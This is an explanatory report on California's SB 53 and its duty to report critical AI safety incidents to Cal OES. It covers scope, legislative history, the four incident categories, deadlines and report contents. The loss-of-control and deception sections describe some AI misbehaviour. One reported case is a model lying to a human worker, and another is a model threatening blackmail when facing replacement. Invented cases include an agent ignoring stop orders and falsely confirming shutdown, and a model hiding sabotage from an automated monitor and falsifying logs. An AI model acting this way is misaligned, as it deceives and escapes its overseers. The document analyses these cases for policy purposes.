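# Reporting critical AI safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53

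## What is the reporting duty, whom does it bind, and why does an emergency agency receive the reports?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

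Most of the critical safety incidents on the act's short list involve actual death, injury or large-scale damage, but the act's stated purpose is broader. The findings that open the statute, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), explain that the state wants these reports so that public authorities learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and can respond if models develop capabilities that threaten the public. Before the act, the governance of such models rested largely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to *What is California's AI safety law*, an explainer from the Brookings think tank.

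### Whom the duty binds

SB 53's scope depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model has broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible uses. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach 10^26. The threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its July analysis of the bill. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum while the bill was in draft, put the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars.

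The computation count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards, so a model that started below the threshold can cross it later. A specialised system that only forecasts the weather falls outside the definition, however much computation it used.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, even if the model has not been released. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, and only they face a civil penalty for failing to report.

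SB 53 provides for no public register of the companies it covers, and outsiders can rarely verify how much computation a developer has used, so every list is partly an inference. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that followed the bill closely, named five companies in September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings estimated between five and eight, and included Microsoft. *SB 53 FAQs* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known, at the time, to have passed the computation threshold. Brookings also wrote that no existing model met the threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That contradicts the other accounts and is probably a mistake. If a training run of this size costs less than $100 million, all five companies on the Public Press list can easily afford one, and it would be surprising if any of them had not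 passed the threshold by late 2026, though Microsoft's position is less certain.

A more basic objection to the threshold is that it misses cheap but capable models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised this in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduced in its second analysis of the bill. They mainly criticized the revenue test, which does not affect who must report an incident. But the compute test, the only size test for incident reporting, has a similar weakness. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert study that Newsom had commissioned, advised against using training compute alone. They also warned that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may conclude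 that it does not, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York.

The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. For now, SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their models trained with less computing power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which only the Legislature can change.

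Incident reporting is one of several duties in the act. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages this risk, and must send Cal OES regular summaries of its assessments of the risk from using its own models internally.

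### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate these models. His first, SB 1047, reached the governor in 2024 and would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reporting was a small part of that bill, which would also have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and regulations. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill.

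Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. But he accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to supply that evidence, and their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

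The report has a full chapter on what Bommasani and colleagues call adverse event reporting, a standing system through which companies, users or both tell the government when a product has caused harm or behaved in an unexpected and damaging way. US agencies already collect such reports on vaccine reactions, aircraft incidents and cyberattacks. The argument for doing the same with AI is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might do damage, so a regulator that monitors only for known harms will miss others. If the system defines an incident by its outcome, such as injury or property loss, the regulator can learn of dangers it had not thought to look for.

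Bommasani and colleagues added more practical arguments. Reports can prompt a company to fix a flaw before it becomes expensive, and in aggregate they can reveal weaknesses shared by several companies' systems. A standard format helps government and industry compare what they know. Reporting also costs companies little compared with other forms of regulation, since they incur the cost only when something has gone wrong.

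Handling reports can be expensive. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is estimated to need billions of dollars over ten years to handle mandatory reports of cyber incidents. Companies and professionals also under-report, and evidence on vaccine reactions suggests that compliance can be low even where the law requires a report. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expected reporting to work best on risks that those reporting want solved, or where some legal protection rewards them for coming forward. They also saw that reportable incidents are hard to define, because broad criteria make important reports hard to find among trivial ones, while narrow criteria can exclude the unforeseen events that justified the system.

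Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrowly defined set of harms, reviewing incoming reports often, and revising the criteria in light of them. They also recommended requiring reports from developers and accepting voluntary ones from users. SB 53 follows them in starting narrowly and in letting members of the public file reports alongside developers, but it does much less about revision. They suggested that lawmakers consider letting the responsible agency expand the criteria as it learned, but Cal OES has no such power. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident either, so expanding that definition requires a new law.

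SB 53 did not include the reporting duty when the Senate first passed it, 37 to 0, in May 2025. At that point the bill covered a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. The duty was added in July, when Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that large AI companies would have to report critical safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 15 days. The terms changed considerably over the next two months.

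| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Committee amendments of 16 July | Text of 5 September, now law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours, to law enforcement, for an imminent threat | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who must report | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, but only with annual revenue above $100 million | Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue |
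| Models covered | All the developer's foundation models | All the developer's foundation models | Frontier models only |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The record includes reasons for some of these changes. The 24-hour rule came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In July, the committee compared the bill with New York's RAISE Act, which set a 72-hour reporting deadline and was awaiting the governor's decision. The committee asked whether 15 days was fast enough, and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an imminent threat. Law enforcement could act faster than the Attorney General if a developer found that its model had helped someone build a bioweapon. The committee also added the $100 million revenue test to spare start-ups.

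There is little public explanation for the casualty threshold. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 had come from, and by September it had dropped to 50. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill in the September text "to address opposition concerns". He had raised the revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and excluded models below the compute threshold. He had also limited some categories of incident to events that cause actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, was reportable in the July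 text whether or not it caused harm, but is reportable under the final text only if it results in death or bodily injury.

The committee's list omits two changes. The first widened the duty by requiring frontier developers to report regardless of revenue. Elsewhere in the analysis, the committee explained this as part of a two-tier design, with a baseline for all companies and heavier obligations for well-resourced ones. The second changed the recipient of the reports from the Attorney General to Cal OES, and the committee gave no reason for it.

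### Why Cal OES?

Nobody involved seems to have publicly explained the switch. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) named Cal OES as the recipient without comment in its summary before the Senate's final vote, but the same document reprinted a statement from Wiener's office that still listed the Attorney General as the recipient. Mebust told the San Francisco Public Press that the September changes grew out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who had wanted which edits, and why, a spokesperson for Wiener said the office was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener himself could not recall many of the details that month, and in November he still could not recall key details of the late changes, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion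 of Whistleblower Protections*.

Cost may have been one reason for moving the reports to Cal OES. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, expected that running the reporting system and enforcing the act would require eight staff and outside consultants, at a cost of about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards. It told legislators it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated those figures in September and gave none for Cal OES, so it is unclear whether the move saved money or only shifted the expense to another agency.

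Cal OES's existing work offers a better rationale, though again no legislator is on record as giving it. The agency coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave it $3 billion, most of it federal money, and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 5. Its divisions include disaster response and recovery, public safety communications and homeland security, and it distributes state and federal grants, including funds for crime victims. It also carries out the state's homeland security strategy, which includes overseeing the State Threat Assessment System and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

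SB 53 reports go to the Cybersecurity Integration Center, an office that ordinarily handles warnings about computer systems. State law makes it the central hub of state government's cybersecurity work and has it coordinate the exchange of information with other organisations. Its website hosts the reporting portal, on Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports in confidence. The portal also takes the summaries of risk from internal use. The same page offers California's state, local and tribal bodies free membership of a national network for sharing cybersecurity information.

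A company may report more candidly to an emergency agency than to the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under SB 53. Aviation has a similar arrangement. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects safety reports on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Bommasani and colleagues cite this system as an example of confidential reporting. California separates reporting from enforcement less strictly, because Cal OES is allowed to pass the reports to other state agencies.

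A cybersecurity centre is an obvious place to send a report about stolen model weights or an attack that an AI system carried out on its own, but a less obvious place to report that a model has helped someone make a pathogen. In that case, much would depend on whether Cal OES shared the report with agencies that have the relevant expertise, as Bommasani and colleagues advise.

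## What counts as a critical safety incident?

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of four events involving a frontier model: (1) someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, resulting in death or injury; (2) a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm; (3) a loss of control over the model causes death or injury; or (4) the model deceives its developer in a way that reveals greater catastrophic risk. An event must meet every element of at least one of these descriptions to count.

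SB 53 defines some terms, including "model weight", "property" and "catastrophic risk", but not "loss of control", "deceptive techniques", "bodily injury", "serious injury" or "cyberattack". It also has no separate definition of "incident", as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, which favours a broad reading of vague terms, but they cannot remove a plain requirement such as a death or an injury. The developer's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide what the undefined terms mean.

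### Unauthorized access to model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's account checks, filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

This category covers incidents in which someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. Exfiltrating the weights means copying them out of the systems that hold them.

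The act does not specify who the intruder must be. Elsewhere it requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", so a dishonest employee probably counts, as a foreign hacker would. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would seem to count too. But a company that publishes its weights for anyone to download has authorized the access, so if someone then uses that model to hurt people, the event falls outside this category.

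Any injury to a person is enough, even a minor one, but property damage is not. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second definition of "critical safety incident", which covers all foundation models and adds property damage or loss to the possible results of a weight theft. That definition helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection (those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents) and does not change what a developer must report.

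The whistleblower wording is easy to confuse with the wording that governs reporting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which tests criteria for escalating AI incidents against ten documented cases and variations on them, quotes the whistleblower wording as though it governed reporting. Its main criticism of the weight-theft category still holds. A theft becomes reportable when it leads to injury. The developer may see that someone has taken its weights, but any injury will happen outside its systems, where it may never learn of it.

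### Harm from a catastrophic risk

The second category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material. The danger must be that more than 50 people will die or suffer serious injuries, or that property damage or loss will exceed $1 billion, and that the way a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a frontier model will contribute materially to that harm. Including storage presumably covers a model stolen from the developer's servers.

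The deaths, injuries or losses must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
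- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the list by comparing frontier models with older technology. A search engine might direct someone to material on the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that material and guide the user through making a new one. The committee cited an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with companies that might fill DNA orders without screening them. The act does not specify how good the help must be to count as "expert-level assistance", so it is uncertain whether such answers qualify.

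The final text's cyberattack provision covers only attacks with no meaningful human supervision. The July 2025 draft was broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final text, if a criminal gang directed a model step by step through a hack that destroyed $3 billion of property, the event would probably not qualify unless the model had also evaded someone's control. Help with weapons counts even if a human directs every step.

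The provision on crimes raises a different problem, because murder and theft depend partly on the offender's state of mind. To apply the provision, someone must imagine a human doing what the model did and decide what that human would have intended. The act contains no guidance on how to do this.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further:

- **Publicly accessible information.** A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer cannot rely on this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Much may depend on the words "substantially similar form", since a model can assemble scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published.
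- **Lawful activity of the federal government.** A lawful military operation would be an example.
- **No material contribution.** This exclusion applies when a model causes harm in combination with other software but did not materially contribute to it. It largely repeats a requirement of the main definition.

A separate provision excludes lost equity value from property damage, so a $5 billion fall in a company's market value would not count towards the $1 billion threshold. Property can otherwise be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data may well count, but lost business is more doubtful. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) summarizes the threshold as $1 billion in "economic damages", which is a looser term than the act's "damage to, or loss of, property".

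The requirement of a single incident matters as much as the numerical thresholds. The July draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text omits "scheme" and "course of conduct", and Gomez and colleagues note that it has no rule for adding related incidents together. EU rules, by contrast, require banks and other financial firms to aggregate technology failures that share a root cause. Suppose a model exploited the same software flaw at twelve companies over a month and caused $100 million of damage at each. The total would be $1.2 billion, but SB 53 does not specify whether this would be one incident or twelve. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem for AI incident rules generally.

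Harm that builds up gradually fits the definition even less well. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Even if a model contributed to some of those cases, there would be no single incident to report, and ordinary conversation is not on the act's list of conduct.

Defining an incident in terms of a risk creates two further uncertainties. The more practical one is whether harm below the thresholds can ever count. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon that could have killed thousands but killed ten, a developer could argue that the risk of more than 50 casualties had not materialized. That seems the more natural reading, although one could reply that the dangerous event did occur and was less harmful than feared. The other uncertainty is whether a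 catastrophe that nobody could have anticipated counts. The definition covers only a "foreseeable" risk, so read literally it excludes the kind of event that Bommasani and colleagues most wanted a reporting system to catch, although few developers would want to make that argument after a catastrophe.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that if a law covers only massive damage or loss of life, the reports will contain little that the government does not already know. This is mostly right, but the government could know of a disaster without knowing that a model played a part. After an unexplained disease outbreak, for example, the developer might be the only party with records of a user asking how to make the pathogen.

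### Loss of control

The third category requires a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. As with stolen weights, one injured person is enough. Deciding what counts as a loss of control is harder. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries provide enough support for a common, clear definition.

Definitions of loss of control vary widely in scope. The strictest comes from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss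 of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is broader still, describing models that operate "in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer".

Suppose an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, spends twenty minutes ignoring commands to stop. In that time it switches off a factory's ventilation, and a worker collapses and breaks an arm. Engineers then shut the agent down without much trouble. This is not a loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because regaining control was easy. It probably is under the EU's wording and clearly is under the committee's. The committee's wording would also cover an agent that never disobeyed anyone but did harm while nobody was watching it.

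One of the broader readings seems more likely to be right. California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, and the instruction to construe SB 53 liberally also supports a broader reading. The injury threshold does too, because a rule that applies as soon as one person is hurt would fit poorly with a definition designed for failures that may be impossible to reverse.

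Property damage does not count here either, however large. The July draft covered a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", but the final text does not. Some summaries of the law get this wrong. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists loss of control that results in "major property damage" among the incidents a developer must report. Such damage is reportable only if it meets the $1 billion test for catastrophic risk or the event also fits the deception category.

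The exclusions from catastrophic risk do not apply to this category. If a frontier model escaped control and injured someone while a federal agency was lawfully using it, the developer would still have to report the incident, despite the exclusion for lawful federal activity. However, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Deceiving the developer

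The fourth category requires no injury or damage. It has five elements:

1. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques.
2. It uses them against its own developer.
3. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
5. The manner in which it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Some well-known examples of AI misbehaviour fail one or more of these tests. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how OpenAI's GPT-4 tried during testing to hire a human worker online to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, it claimed to be a person with impaired vision. This lie deceived the worker, not OpenAI. The committee also described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and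 was having an affair. The model indicated it would blackmail him. This was more a threat than a deception, and it happened in a scenario researchers had constructed.

The exception for evaluations makes sense because developers try to provoke deception in order to study it, and a duty to report every success would discourage this research and overwhelm Cal OES with reports. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". A test of chemistry knowledge has a different purpose, so if a model deceived its developer during one, on a natural reading the exception would not apply.

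Deception is difficult to establish. Arnold and Llerena call it notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. For example, a model working on a slow program might switch off the program's activity log to hide something, or as a crude way to make the program run faster. If the model then told its developer that the log was still running, that would be evidence of concealment. The act does not specify what evidence is sufficient.

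The Legislature added the catastrophic risk requirement after July. The earlier draft would have required a developer to report any deception aimed at subverting its controls or monitoring, unless it happened during the relevant kind of evaluation. Under the final text, the deception must also demonstrate a material increase in risk, but the text gives no baseline for measuring that increase. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's capabilities also increase the possible consequences of its actions, so it is hard to say when an increase is large enough to be material.

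A large frontier developer's safety framework may be the best benchmark. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If an incident showed that a model had passed one of those thresholds when the developer believed it had not, the case for reporting would be strong. A smaller frontier developer may have no such framework.

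Arnold and Llerena also object to the category because a developer may need a thorough investigation to find out whether an event involved deception or demonstrated greater risk, yet the purpose of a report is to bring that kind of information to light. The objection is strongest in ambiguous cases. If a model has clearly lied about disabling a safety system, the developer will not need much investigation.

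### Five invented events

The following events are invented. Each involves a frontier model, and the table gives the most likely classification.

| Event | Deciding element | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No death or bodily injury | No |
| The thieves use the stolen weights in an attack that injures one person | The injury results from the theft | Yes, as unauthorized access to weights |
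| An agent outside its developer's control causes $200 million of damage and no injuries | No injury, and damage below $1 billion | No, unless it also deceived the developer |
| The same agent disrupts a hospital, and a patient is injured | The loss of control causes the injury | Yes, as loss of control |
| A model hides sabotage from monitors during ordinary internal coding | Whether this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, as deception |

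Suppose hackers break into a developer's servers and copy the weights of its best frontier model, but nobody dies or is injured. This theft fits no category of critical safety incident. Unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The same is true of a loss of control, which could otherwise describe the theft because the developer cannot govern what the copy does. Even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, the theft does not qualify as a catastrophic loss of property, because the model itself must do something on the act's list of conduct, and here humans did the stealing. The category for deception by a model does not apply either, since the model deceived no one.

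Three months later, the thieves use the stolen model to break into a water treatment plant. They tamper with its equipment, causing a chemical leak that burns a worker. Every element of the weights category is now present, though the developer might dispute whether the injury "results" from the theft. That argument would be reasonable if the thieves had used the model only to write an email they could easily have written themselves, but weak if the model had found the flaw that let them in. The larger obstacle to reporting is that the developer may never discover that its model was involved.

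**The runaway agent.** A developer's agent keeps running on rented servers after engineers order it to stop. Over two days it deletes records belonging to several shipping companies, which cost $200 million to repair. Evading a developer's control is on the catastrophic-risk list, but the damage is a fifth of the required $1 billion. The loss-of-control category does not apply because nobody was hurt. Under the July draft, the developer would have had to report this event.

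The $200 million of damage alone does not make the event reportable, but the event would probably be reportable if the agent had also sent its developer false confirmation that it had shut down. The agent would then have used a deceptive technique to subvert the developer's controls outside any evaluation, and the damage would be good evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

If the agent also disables a hospital's medication system, and a patient receives the wrong dose and suffers kidney damage, the developer must then report a loss of control, even if the agent caused no other damage. If the engineers had regained control within an hour, a developer that favoured the strictest definition might deny that it had ever lost control. And if the outage had only delayed treatment for a patient who was already ill, the parties could disagree about whether the agent caused the harm,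 or whether a worsening illness is a "bodily injury".

Suppose an employee asks a model to tidy up some of the company's internal software. The model inserts a flaw and spreads it across several small changes so that the company's automated monitor will not detect it. An engineer finds the flaw before it causes harm. The model appears to have used a deceptive technique to defeat its developer's monitoring during ordinary work. No customer was using the model, but the act also covers internal use, and its report form must record whether an incident involved such use.

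Whether the developer should report the sabotage then depends on what it shows about catastrophic risk. If the flaw weakened a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, or the system that monitors the company's other agents, the developer should report it. If the model had only disguised a failed software test to make its work appear finished, the developer could more plausibly treat it as routine cheating. Many real cases will probably fall between these two.

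Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt or any property is lost; the other three require harm. Those three can still serve as warnings, since one injury from a stolen model or a runaway agent could alert the state to a much larger danger. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the purpose of reporting as identifying and mitigating potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", and the definition is poorly suited to that purpose. It excludes the theft of a dangerous model until someone is hurt, and it excludes expert help with a biological weapon if the police arrest the user before the weapon is released.

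Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a high bar, and warn that the lighter burden on companies may leave governments with less information for dealing with future harms. The July draft had two categories that required no harm, the theft of weights and deception. In the final text, only deception still requires no harm, and the developer has to judge what counts as deception and how much additional risk is material, because the act defines neither.

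## How soon must a developer report, to whom, and what must the report say?

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal research site CounselStack reproduces. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights in January and use them in an attack that injures someone in April. If the developer first learns of the injury and its cause in June, its 15 days begin in June. The section doesn't limit how long after an incident the discovery can come, so a developer must still report an incident it discovers a year later.

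### When does a developer "discover" an incident?

SB 53 does not define "discover," which matters because a company may notice odd activity long before it understands what it has seen.

The deadline depends on what counts as discovering the incident. Suppose a monitoring system flags unusual network traffic from a developer's internal coding agent on 1 June, and the engineer on duty takes it for a bug. On 20 June a colleague finds that the agent had falsified its activity logs to get around the company's controls, then weakened a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. On 2 July the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident. The report is due on 16 June if the alert counts as the discovery, 5 July if the colleague's finding does, and 17 July if the lawyers' conclusion does.

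The middle date seems best, because by 20 June the developer knew the facts that made the event reportable, even if it had not yet concluded that the event qualified. The earliest date is hard to defend, because the 15 days run from discovering "the critical safety incident", not from the first sign of one, and the developer would have missed its deadline before anyone knew of the deception. The latest date has some support in the text, because the report must explain why the incident qualifies, which is hard to do before deciding that it does. But it would let a company extend its deadline by putting off the legal review.

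A developer may fail to discover an incident as soon as it should have. Federal health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it, and they count the knowledge of almost any employee. SB 53 has no similar wording. Read literally, it allows a developer with poor monitoring to discover and report incidents late without missing a deadline. A large frontier developer has less room to do this because it must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

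A company's internal procedures may therefore provide the best evidence of when it discovered an incident. OpenAI has formal plans for AI safety incidents, with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, according to a company statement published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The date an alert crossed one of those thresholds would be a natural one to examine in a dispute. The institute found no information about Google DeepMind having a comparable framework for reporting serious incidents, though it was writing before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with the act, and those plans cover how it would respond to a safety incident.

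### The 24-hour rule

A developer must disclose an incident sooner, within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority if it learns that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". The section does not state when the 24 hours begin, but the natural starting point is when the developer discovers the risk, which may be days after it discovers the incident.

The 24-hour report is required even if only one person is at risk, but not if the threat is only to property, however valuable. The harm must also still be possible, so if an agent injured someone last week and engineers have since shut it down permanently, the developer has to file only the 15-day report.

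The developer has to decide which authority to tell. The section requires one that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", and gives as examples any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority need not be Cal OES, or even a Californian agency. If a runaway AI agent threatened patients in an Ohio hospital, the local police or the FBI would be a more sensible choice. Cal OES might sometimes qualify, since the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as a public safety agency. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted urgent cases to go to law enforcement for speed, so a developer that only filled in Cal OES's web form would be taking a considerable risk.

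The section also requires the developer to make the disclosure "as required by law". The wording is obscure, but it probably means the developer must follow any other law that specifies which agency to tell. The disclosure has no prescribed form, so a telephone call would presumably be enough.

The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require harm that has already happened, so it does not cover some imminent threats. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have copied its weights and plan to use them against a hospital tomorrow. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft is not a critical safety incident, and SB 53 does not require the developer to notify anyone. The committee's own example, a developer detecting that its model has helped make a bioweapon, has the same problem if the weapon has not yet harmed anyone.

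The likely cause is the order of the legislators' changes. They wrote the 24-hour rule in July 2025, and when they narrowed the definition of an incident in September, they narrowed the emergency rule with it. Most developers would surely call the police in either case, but the law should not depend on that. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced state recommendations, dated 18 November 2026, for wider incident reporting. These proposals do not change the current deadlines.

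### Does the 24-hour disclosure replace the 15-day report?

A developer that tells the police about an emergency within 24 hours almost certainly must still report it to Cal OES within 15 days. The 15-day duty is "Subject to paragraph (2)", the 24-hour rule, which could be read as making an exception for emergencies. But the two paragraphs require different communications to different recipients, and a developer can easily comply with both. If telling the police were enough, Cal OES might never learn of the most dangerous incidents, because nothing in the act requires the police to pass the information on.

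The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the same view. After alerting law enforcement, it wrote, developers would "still have 15 days to report the critical incident to OES". The statute does not restart the 15 days after that alert, though the committee's sentence could be read that way. The synopsis at the front of the same analysis is inconsistent with this account. It counts the 15 days from the incident itself and introduces the 24-hour rule with "unless", as if the 24-hour deadline replaced the 15-day one.

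Several law firms' summaries have similar problems. McGuireWoods (2025) wrote that developers must report to Cal OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. A compliance officer relying on that summary alone might report an imminent danger to Cal OES within a day and never contact the police. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) correctly said that urgent disclosures go to "appropriate authorities", but presented them as an exception to the 15-day rule. It also mentioned the reporting duty only for large frontier developers, though smaller ones must report too, and left deception by a model out of its list of incidents. ZwillGen correctly applied the duty to all frontier developers. Morrison Foerster kept closest to the statute and noted that the 15 days run from discovery.

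### What the report must contain

The act requires Cal OES to set up a reporting mechanism that includes four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The third item need only be a short description of the incident, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a detailed description of the event". The required items do not include the name of the model, the number of people hurt, the steps the developer has taken to contain the problem, or the technical records that would let an outsider check the account. Cal OES could probably add questions to its form, because the mechanism must "include" the four items but is not limited to them. It is less clear that a developer would have to answer the added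 questions.

The four required items also omit the date of discovery, which Cal OES needs to tell whether a report is on time. A report filed in June about an event in January could be on time or months late, depending on when the developer discovered the event. New York nonetheless adopted the same four items in *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026).

The second item takes the most work. A developer reporting deception must explain why the model's behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which may be the hardest question in the investigation. In a September 2025 letter on the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations accepted that 15 days might be a reasonable period, but argued that the deadline should be flexible because a company may not know all the facts by then.

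The act lets a developer submit an amended report if it learns more after filing its initial one, so it can report what it knows by the deadline and add the rest later. This partly answers the trade associations' objection, which then applies mainly when the missing fact determines whether the event is reportable at all. Even then, a developer that has not yet established the essential facts can argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident.

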